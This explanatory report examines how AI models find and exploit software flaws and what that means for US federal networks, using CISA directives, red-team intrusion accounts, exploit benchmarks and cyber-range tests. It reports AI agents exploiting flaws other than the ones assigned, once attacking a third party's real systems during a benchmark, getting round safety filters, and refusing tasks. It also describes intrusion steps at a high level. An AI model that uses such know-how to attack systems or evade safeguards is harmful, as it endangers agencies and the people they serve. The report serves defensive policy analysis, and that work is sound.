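# AI Exploitation of Software Vulnerabilities in US Federal Networks and the Role of Internet Exposure

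## Internet-facing systems, internal systems and the steps between them

Nearly all the software that US federal agencies run has vulnerabilities, which are flaws in its code or configuration that let people do things they should not be able to do. AI models can now find many of these flaws and, for some, write an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. The danger to the government depends a good deal on where the flawed software runs. Anyone with an internet connection can try an exploit against a public website, but an attacker has to get into an office network before trying one against a personnel database there.

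*BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets federal patching deadlines partly by whether the flawed system is open to the public internet. But AI agents (models that run tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction) might also break into networks and move between the systems inside them. If so, being off the internet would protect a system less than it used to.

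### What makes a system internet-facing

A system is internet-facing if a stranger can reach it from the public internet. Examples include an agency's website and the remote-access gateway that employees use to log in from home. The gateway is exposed because it has to accept a connection before it can check who is connecting. Only someone with access to the surrounding network can reach an internal system, such as a personnel database or a file server.

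The patching directive uses the term "publicly exposed". CERT/CC, a vulnerability research group at Carnegie Mellon University, published a guide to applying it. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* counts an asset as publicly exposed if "unauthenticated or untrusted entities" can reach it over a public network. The asset's physical location doesn't matter, so a machine in an agency's own building can be publicly exposed and a server in a rented data centre can be internal. The first step in CISA's *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance* is to find out which systems can be reached from the internet, because many organisations expose weaknesses without knowing it.

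The line between internet-facing and internal systems is blurry in practice, partly because an attacker's data can reach machines that the attacker can't connect to. *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), from FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, gives the example of a database that accepts connections only from one application server on a private network. Nobody on the internet can connect to the database, but a visitor can send something malicious to the website in front of it, and the application passes that data to the database, which acts on it. FedRAMP (2026) therefore applies the label "internet-reachable" to the flaw and the machine that processes the data. A flaw counts if data from the public internet might trigger it, even on a machine with no direct route to or from the internet. CERT/CC's test concerns access to the asset,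 so on a plain reading the same database would not count as exposed.

Remote access causes a different problem. An agency puts a gateway on the internet so that its internal systems don't have to be there, but an attacker who takes over the gateway then has a connection to those systems. The emergency directives listed in CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* include ones on two remote-access products, Pulse Connect Secure in 2021 and Ivanti Connect Secure in 2024. A later directive concerned Cisco equipment that connects an organisation's separate sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*, attackers were already exploiting a flaw that could give administrator access to someone with no login. In response to another emergency directive, on F5 network devices, FedRAMP (2025) passed on the warning that an attacker could take credentials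 stored on the device and use them to move through the rest of the network.

Access to cloud services depends less on a machine's position on a network and more on login credentials, which contractors also hold. Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach* reports that in May 2026 a security firm's scanner found a contractor's public code repository containing administrator credentials for three government cloud servers and plain-text passwords for dozens of internal CISA systems. CISA concluded that nobody had used the credentials outside its own environment. An attacker with a password for an internal system still needs a route to it, but administrator credentials for a cloud server may well be enough to get in.

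Classified networks are the extreme case of an internal system. Agencies keep Secret and Top Secret information on separate systems, and data passes between levels through controlled crossing points called "cross-domain solutions". Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency develops requirements for these products and tests them. Someone on the public internet has no ordinary path in, and would need an insider, a tampered device or a flaw in the crossing. A network isolated from the internet can still be large, however. The same memorandum orders a report on providing cloud services to civilian agencies at the Secret and Top Secret levels, and an attacker who got into such a shared environment might be able to move widely within it.

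### The order of an intrusion

Security specialists have standard names for the steps an attacker takes to reach an internal system. A foothold is the attacker's first working access to a machine or account inside the network. Privilege escalation is using limited rights to gain administrator rights. Lateral movement is moving from one machine or account to others and, if successful, to the target. The order can vary, since an attacker may have to escalate privileges again on each new machine.

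In 2023, a CISA red team (people authorised to attack an organisation in order to test it) went through all of these steps at a large federal civilian agency (CISA, 2024). The team first got in through a known flaw in public web software that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The exploit ran on an application server behind the public web server, which illustrates FedRAMP's point about reachability in a live federal network. There the team found old backup files and recovered the weak password of an administrator account from them. Servers in that part of the network had mostly the same accounts, so the password gave the team access to much of it, including sensitive servers with no internet access.

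The team then got stuck because it had no credentials for the agency's Windows network. It started again with phishing emails, and one employee's mistake gave it access to a workstation. A password file that a former employee had left on an open file share gave it most of the further access it needed. Two of the privileged accounts in the file had passwords that nobody had changed in over eight years. The team took control of the whole Windows network, confirmed access to its most sensitive servers, and moved into a partner organisation's network. The agency's defenders noticed none of this during the attack phase. By CISA's account, once the team had the workstation, the rest of the Windows attack relied on passwords and stolen login sessions, with no exploit for an unpatched program.

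Real intruders took a similar path through another large civilian agency in July 2024. CISA (2025) traced them from a public-facing GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, to a web server and then to a database server. They moved between servers mainly by guessing passwords. The agency didn't notice them for three weeks, although its security software had raised an alert on the first server after four days.

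An organisation can be good at stopping an initial intrusion and bad at limiting an attacker's movement afterwards, or the reverse. In August 2026, CISA published the results of two more red team tests, this time at critical infrastructure organisations. One set of defenders stopped the initial intrusion, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. The testers resumed on the assumption that a breach had already happened, and still took full control of the organisation's domain, the central system that manages its accounts and machines. Paganini (2026) reported in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that nobody at the other organisation knew about the breach until CISA told them. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026), neither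 organisation had put access conditions on the cloud accounts that programs, rather than people, use to log in.

### Finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it

"AI can hack X" may refer to any of several steps in an attack. An attacker has to find the flaw, by reading code or running scans, and write an exploit that works, at least on a test machine. The exploit then has to work on a particular live system, which may run a different version, sit behind a filter, or have monitoring software that looks for this sort of activity.

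Many flaws and attempted attacks don't progress from one of these stages to the next. According to FedRAMP's 2026 rules, most flaws that scanners find are unlikely to be exploitable, because exploitation would require circumstances that don't arise in normal operation. Live systems also present difficulties for attackers. The 2024 intruders apparently failed to load an extension on the first GeoServer. They tried a public exploit for a 2016 Linux flaw to gain administrator rights, and they did gain greater rights, but CISA could not establish how. A suspicious file on the database server eventually led to their detection.

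An attacker may not need to discover the vulnerability. Someone has to discover a zero-day, which is a vulnerability the maker has not yet fixed, usually because it does not know of the flaw. Neither federal case above involved a zero-day at the point of entry. The GeoServer flaw had been public for 11 days when the intruders first used it, and a patch already existed for the flaw the red team used to get in. For flaws like these, an AI model could speed up writing the exploit and working out where to use it.

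### Which federal systems fall under CISA

CISA's directives bind federal civilian agencies but not a large and sensitive part of the government. Title 44 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, issue such directives, but not for national security systems or for Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on their agencies' missions. Contractors' systems can also fall within these exclusions.

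Under the U.S. Code, a system can count as a national security system because of what it does (such as intelligence, military command or weapons) or because it is classified. Routine payroll, finance and personnel systems do not qualify merely because they are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Civilian departments also own some national security systems, and the White House memorandum assigns rule-making for those to a separate body, the Committee on National Security Systems.

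CISA's BOD 26-04 also applies to agency information on systems that third parties run on the agency's behalf, though the law firm blog Inside Privacy notes that it binds contractors directly only where their contracts require it. Cloud providers meet it through FedRAMP, whose matching rules on evaluating and reporting flaws take effect on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. AFCEA reported that CISA would like military organisations to take similar steps, but CISA has no authority to make them do so.

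### Putting numbers on the difference

The steps of an intrusion suggest a simple way to compare the same flaw in two places. For a flaw in an internal system:

P(compromise) = P(foothold) × P(reaching the system, given a foothold) × P(exploiting the flaw, given reach)

For an internet-facing system that attackers try to exploit, the first two terms are close to 1, because the attacker needs no foothold and can reach the system by definition. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the third term. The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

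| Illustrative case | Foothold | Reach | Exploit | Internal risk | Risk if exposed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| AI improves exploitation only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% | 80% | 20 |
| AI improves all three steps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 19% | 80% | about 4 |

The ratio in the last column is 1 divided by (foothold × reach), because the exploitation term appears in both risks and cancels. If AI models get much better only at writing exploits, both risks rise by the same factor, and exposure remains as good a guide as before to which flaw to fix first. The ratio shrinks only when it gets easier to gain a foothold or move inside the network. In the third row, the internal risk has grown about nineteenfold from the starting point, while the exposed risk has grown fourfold. The exposed system is still the worse one to leave unpatched,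 but delaying a patch on the internal system is much riskier than it was.

Judging whether exposure matters less than it did therefore requires evidence about the first two terms. A test in which a model writes exploits on a lab machine does not provide that evidence, even when the model performs very well.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the steps before it. It is less safe to assume that the steps can be estimated separately, for example by taking a foothold rate from breach records and an exploitation rate from a lab, because a badly run agency is probably bad at several things at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agency has a foothold chance of 0.18 and a reach of 0.9, and another has 0.02 and 0.1, with exploitation at 0.2 for both. The average foothold chance and reach are the table's starting values, 0.1 and 0.5, which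 give a risk of 1%. The true average risk across the two agencies is about 1.6%, nearly all of it from the first.

The table also uses the same chance of exploitation for internet-facing and internal systems. The chance for an internal server could be higher, because it might get less monitoring and slower patching, or lower, because an attacker might set off alarms on the way to it. In the 2023 test, CISA found no noticeable extra protection on the sensitive Windows servers its team reached.

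The chance of a foothold, the first term in the formula, depends on how long and how often attackers try, as well as how skilled they are. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, 35 of them give about a 30% chance of at least one foothold, so AI could raise this term just by letting attackers try more often. The formula covers only compromise through the flaw itself. Patching the flaw would not keep out an intruder who reaches the personnel database with a valid administrator password.

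## Tests of AI models on finding flaws and writing exploits

In most tests of AI hacking, researchers give the model a program, usually with the source code, and ask it to find a flaw or build an exploit against a copy running next to it. The model doesn't have to gain access first, so these tests relate to the last term of the formula above, the chance of exploiting a flaw once the attacker can reach it. That chance rose quickly in 2026. In May, the best model on one large benchmark exploited 17% of the known flaws it was given. By September, a newer model had reached 42% on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, though with no time limit.

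### Finding flaws nobody knew about

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before similar models became common. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

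*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and asked the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a vulnerability. The model had rated how likely each file was to contain flaws, and each copy of the model started on a different file, with the most likely files first. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another copy then filtered out the trivial findings. Most of the flaws were memory-safety errors, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. A standard tool reliably detects these errors when they occur, so the researchers could tell real flaws from false reports.

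Contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. The 198 were probably not a typical sample, since Anthropic sends its most severe findings to reviewers first.

The best-known finding is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The flaw lets a remote attacker crash a machine but not control it. Carlini and colleagues also describe two other flaws, neither of which gave an attacker access. They think the first, a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, would be hard to exploit. The second is in a program for running virtual machines, and the model tried and failed to exploit it.

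Outside users had more trouble with false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for many websites, found that models asked to look for bugs will report them whether or not the code has any, and that the hedged findings "vastly outnumber the solid ones". Mythos Preview was better, particularly at combining flaws into a working demonstration. False alarms are a bigger nuisance for defenders than for attackers, because a maintainer has to read every report, while an attacker can run each candidate exploit and keep the ones that work.

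David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that finding flaws was never the problem: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." The break-ins at the two civilian agencies described earlier support his point, since the attackers got in through flaws that were already public. But unfixed flaws are more dangerous if attackers can write exploits for them in hours rather than weeks.

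### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

The largest test of exploit-writing, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), used 898 flaws that maintainers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the AI agent got the source code, a compiled copy, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch.

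The agent then had two hours to run code on a separate target machine with rights it was not supposed to have. To prove success, it had to retrieve a secret string from the target. A second AI agent, acting as a judge, checked whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. When human experts labelled 58 of these attempts, one AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

The number before each arrow in the table is how many flaws the model exploited with standard defences off. The number after it is how many of those flaws the model could still exploit with the defences on.

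| Model | Programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

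Real servers normally have defences like these turned on, such as loading code at unpredictable memory addresses, so the second numbers better reflect what an attacker would face. With the defences on, Mythos Preview had about 70% fewer successful exploits and GPT-5.5 had more than 80% fewer.

In other ways, the test understates what the models can do. Each model got one attempt per flaw, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers let it run for six hours. The totals also exclude cases in which the agent got the secret by exploiting a different flaw, even though that would serve an attacker just as well. This happened 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one, but occasionally it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched elsewhere in the program.

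The 42% figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026. On the same test, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%. OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark with 869 flaws and limited how much text a model could produce instead of how much time it had, so these changes may explain part of the rise since May.

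ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, is a better guide for a newly issued patch because it also gives the agent the patch. A program, not an AI judge, checks how far each exploit gets, from reaching the faulty code to the final stage of running any code the attacker likes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached it at all, on two flaws and with the help of custom tooling.

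By September GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but memory may have inflated the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one case in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different flaw from the following year and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 V8 flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder. Still, at least for V8, 39% is a much better estimate than 100% of how often Astra could exploit a flaw patched last week.

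Carlini and colleagues tried something similar on Linux. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick the promising ones. It picked 40 and wrote working privilege escalation exploits for more than half of them, with no human help after the first prompt. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers checked that it worked by running it and getting administrator rights. (Both of the exploits they published need a permission that most hardened machines disable.)

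In Anthropic's most quoted comparison, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, the test ran the engine without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The improvement between the models is real, but most of these exploits would not have taken over a computer by themselves.

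### Combining flaws, and attacking over a network

Modern software has several layers of defence, so attackers often have to chain flaws together. One flaw might show where something sits in memory, and a second might let the attacker change it. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four flaws to get administrator rights on Linux. It also wrote a browser exploit that used four flaws to break out of the sandbox. In another case, the researchers and the model built a web page that could take control of a visitor's operating system.

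OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could chain vulnerabilities with almost no human guidance. They gave it source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to compromise a browser. After 29 hours it had a working chain of zero-days, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release.

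It also gained administrator rights on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. For this second test, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a chain of several flaws, while the system card, published two days later, says the finished exploit used one.

Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra failed the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result, but both findings could well be right, because the tests used different targets and Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet.

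For an agency, it matters a great deal whether an exploit works over a network or only locally, on a machine where the attacker can already run programs. In the clearest case, the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them, because of the kernel's layered defences. All its successful Linux kernel exploits were local.

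It did better against FreeBSD, another operating system. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service and, with no human help, wrote an exploit that gives someone with no login complete control of the server. This flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the defences that would normally block such an attack did not apply to that part of the code. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could exploit the flaw from anywhere on the internet, but that is true only if the server accepts connections from the internet. Most organisations keep file servers on internal networks, where an attacker would first need to get into the network but would not need a password for the server.

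Astra has also found flaws that can be exploited remotely. In Irregular's tests, for example, it found a zero-day in a widely used cloud database that let people without a login read and change any data in it.

Local exploits don't help an attacker get into a network, but they could be useful once the attacker is inside. With a model like Mythos Preview, the 2024 intruders might have had something better than an old public exploit to try on the agency's Linux server. A better local exploit would have added little for CISA's red team, which relied mostly on passwords.

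Browser exploits don't fit clearly into either group. The attacker can't connect to an employee's workstation, but a malicious web page can attack the browser when the employee visits it. These exploits could therefore raise the chance of a foothold as well as the chance of exploitation. None of these tests measured how often this would work on a real agency's staff.

### The cost of attacking rarely used software

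Obscurity has given old, specialised systems some protection. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI will remove it. Writing an exploit takes about the same effort whether one organisation uses the software or a million do, so attackers concentrate on popular products. If AI makes exploits easy to write, niche and custom systems become worth attacking as well.

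For an attacker who wants money, an exploit is worth writing when

N × p × V > F + N × c

where N is the number of installations the attacker can reach, p is the chance that the exploit works on each, V is what a success is worth, F is the cost of writing the exploit and c is the cost of each attempt. Suppose that each installation is worth $5,000 on average after the cost of the attempt. An exploit that costs $100,000 to write pays off only if there are more than 20 installations. One that costs $2,000, roughly the price of the Linux exploit above, pays off with a single installation.

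The benchmark costs suggest that F has fallen this far for some software. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task in ExploitGym, including failed tasks, or roughly $260 per working exploit. Counting only exploits that survived standard defences, the cost was nearly $1,500 each, plus the cost of the second round of tests. But in every case the model started with the source code and a known flaw.

The argument only partly applies to federal systems. Zhuo and colleagues consider a criminal who wants to make money from many victims, and they explicitly exclude the special capabilities of governments. A foreign intelligence service that wants one agency's personnel records has only one target, and might have paid the $100,000 anyway. But it doesn't have enough skilled people to work on every custom system it's interested in. AI would help with that, so the service could attack more agencies at once, including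 less important ones.

Models no longer need the source code to find flaws if they have the compiled program. In SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering on 262 compiled files from 19 privately written programs, Astra fully solved 88.0% at the first attempt. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct source code from closed-source products and then search it for flaws. It found ways to crash servers remotely, take over smartphones and gain administrator rights on desktop computers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw that Astra found on an up-to-date phone by reverse-engineering the system's components.

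Anyone can buy a phone and get a copy of its software, but an outsider who wants to attack an agency's custom benefits system usually has neither the source code nor the compiled program, only what the system shows its users. The attacker would have to probe the live system and risk leaving traces in its logs. None of the results above measures how well a model does that. The programming language may be unfamiliar too. SRE-Bench covers C, C++, Go and Rust, and a COBOL payroll program on a mainframe would be a rather different problem.

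Obscure code could also be easier to attack once someone has a copy. Carlini and colleagues chose heavily audited software because reviewers had already removed nearly all the trivial flaws. Code that only a few contractors have read has not had that scrutiny. And custom systems usually run on ordinary operating systems and libraries, which an attacker can download and study.

An intruder who is already inside the network is in a much better position, because the program may be on a server or file share that the intruder can read. The CISA red team found old backup files and a file of passwords that way. Easier exploit-writing may therefore help intruders attack custom internal systems more than it helps outsiders attack custom systems from the internet.

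### Which models can do this, and who can use them

More than 100 security experts responded to the alarm over Mythos with a letter calling the model "quite good" at this kind of work but "not uniquely good". This is true of finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model already on general release, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists scores of 85.6% for OpenAI's specialised model, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

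The letter understates how good Mythos Preview was at writing exploits in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 was not far behind on ExploitGym and beat it on the Linux kernel, but no other model came close on ExploitBench. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes some of the scepticism to people who had tested an earlier version of the model or used benchmarks where every strong model already scored near the maximum. The lead didn't last. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, and by September Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym.

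Most people can't use these models at full strength. ExploitGym ran its main tests with the companies' safety filters off. When OpenAI's default filters were turned back on for GPT-5.5, they blocked 88% of attempts before the model had used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit with its standard safeguards, and 92% for the vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. Some attackers will get round the filters. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, and there are further filters behind it.

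Open-weight models don't have this obstacle, because anyone can download them and run them without a company's filters, but they were far behind in May. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, exploited four of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, and none when defences were on. It also refused 23 tasks on safety grounds, but Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing.

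Relying on the gap to last would be unwise. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 15 of the tasks. Mythos Preview solved ten times as many, and it was announced while Opus 4.6 was still Anthropic's model for general use. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as good as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

### Conditions the tests leave out

An agent in ExploitGym starts with a connection to its target. If it crashes the target, it can ask for a fresh copy and try again, and no security team is watching. (Agents did once attack another company's real systems during an ExploitGym run, but the benchmark was not designed to measure that.) Someone attacking a personnel database has to reach it first and may have only one try before an alarm goes off. Whether one try is enough depends partly on how reliable the exploit is. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw whose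 public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time.

Researchers have tested evasion much less than exploitation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that work on AI attackers concentrates on finding and exploiting flaws, where tests give quick, clear results. In Irregular's short evasion exercises, Astra succeeded in 52% of its attempts, compared with 100% in the exercises on vulnerability research and exploitation. If that difference carries over to real networks, a well-monitored agency would have a decent chance of catching an AI agent even if all its exploits worked. But these were isolated exercises, and many agencies are not well monitored.

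An unfamiliar configuration can also break a working exploit. Wang and colleagues note that a different version or setting can change the Linux kernel's behaviour so much that each build needs its own approach. In the browser test, Astra needed 12 extra hours to adapt, even though it had the official release to practise on. An attacker outside an agency often has to guess which version a server runs, and a wrong guess can crash the server and alert an administrator.

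## Tests in which AI agents attack a whole network

An agent in an exploit benchmark starts with a connection to the flawed program, whereas in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, it must move from machine to machine. Ranges give some evidence about the middle term of the formula above, the chance that an intruder with a foothold reaches a particular system. That chance rose a great deal in 2026. In April, only one model had completed a small, weakly defended range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised a much better secured network in every run that finished, though no security team was defending it and the agents started with some access.

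### Attacks that start inside the network

AISI's older range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to a full takeover of its network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a route for it to find. AISI acknowledges that its early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

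The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for a newer version and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the gap between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that the earlier version had stalled in the ordinary IT network that comes first in that range.

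Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind on The Last Ones. NIST, the US standards institute, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, which completed the range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026, had reached step 11. An attacker who has the weights can make up for a low success rate by running the model repeatedly, and nothing in this range stops an attack for being too conspicuous.

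AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed the security of the design, automated controls were running, and AISI did not plant a route through the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to ordinary users of the public versions.

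According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's test range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The median cost of a solution was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months designing and building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

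Both Astra models got through the network by doing what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. An agent that experiments like this might be able to handle an agency's custom internal systems, where one that only applies known techniques would have trouble.

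A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The test therefore measures fairly directly what agents can do after a break-in, but it is a poor test of whether they can break in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold.

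Suppose, generously, that an agent as good as Astra always reaches its target once it is inside a network. In the illustrative table above, the chance of reaching the internal system would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the exposed system would be 10 times as risky as the internal one instead of 20. Perfect movement inside networks would therefore only halve the advantage of being off the internet, unless footholds also became easier to get.

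Irregular's CyScenarioBench is a set of attack scenarios in which an agent has to plan a whole attack and recover from failed steps. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra would still not get through every network.

### Getting in compared with moving around

In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested both stages of an attack in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. They ran six AI agents on two sets of tasks, with three runs of each.

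In the first set of tests, the agent got only the web address of an application. The 15 applications were real products with 110 flaws in total: 18 zero-days, 56 published flaws and 36 that the researchers had added. In the second set, the agent got the address of an entry point to a simulated company network and had to take over as many machines as it could. The eight networks had 156 machines in total, of which 113 were decoys. Each run had a two-hour limit.

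| Model | Web flaws, average run | Web flaws, any of three runs | Network targets, average run | Network targets, any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

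(The network figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs in which it refused to continue on safety grounds.)

GPT-5.5's scores of 16.1% on the web test and 31.7% on the network test don't show that moving around a network is easier than getting into one, for two reasons. First, the web score is the share of all flaws that the agent exploited, but an attacker needs only one that lets them in. Over its three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications, though many web flaws expose some data without giving control of the server. Second, the network score covers both stages, because the agent had to take over the first machine by itself before it could go further.

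Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on web applications but compromised less than half as many targets in the networks. Apparently, the two models were about equally good at exploiting a single flaw, but GPT-5.5 was much better at keeping a long attack going.

On the web applications, agents mostly failed because they never found the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. Telling an agent which pages were vulnerable raised its score by up to 22 percentage points. When also told the type of each flaw, GPT-5.5 scored 33.0%.

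Inside the networks, agents wasted many steps on machines that had nothing to exploit. They were also bad at using what they had captured. In one task, the intended route began with taking over a company wiki. The wiki held a password for the server where the company kept its source code, and the code revealed a new flaw in another application. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never got the password. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for this kind of work, failed in the same way. Failing to search properly would have been a serious weakness in a federal network, because CISA's red team at the civilian agency got most of its access from passwords it found by searching.

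In one run, however, GPT-5.5 worked through three separate network segments, so segmentation made the attack longer but did not contain it. The model got administrator rights on the first machine, found a password there for a machine in the second segment, took over that machine and then broke into a server in the third. It stopped one step short of the end because it couldn't find a last set of credentials.

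When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a map of the network and details of its weaknesses, the score rose only to 46.3%, so the agent still failed more often than not. GPT-5.5 was the best model in the study, but OpenAI has since released much better ones, so these percentages only show what agents could do in spring 2026. The list of what goes wrong may stay relevant for longer.

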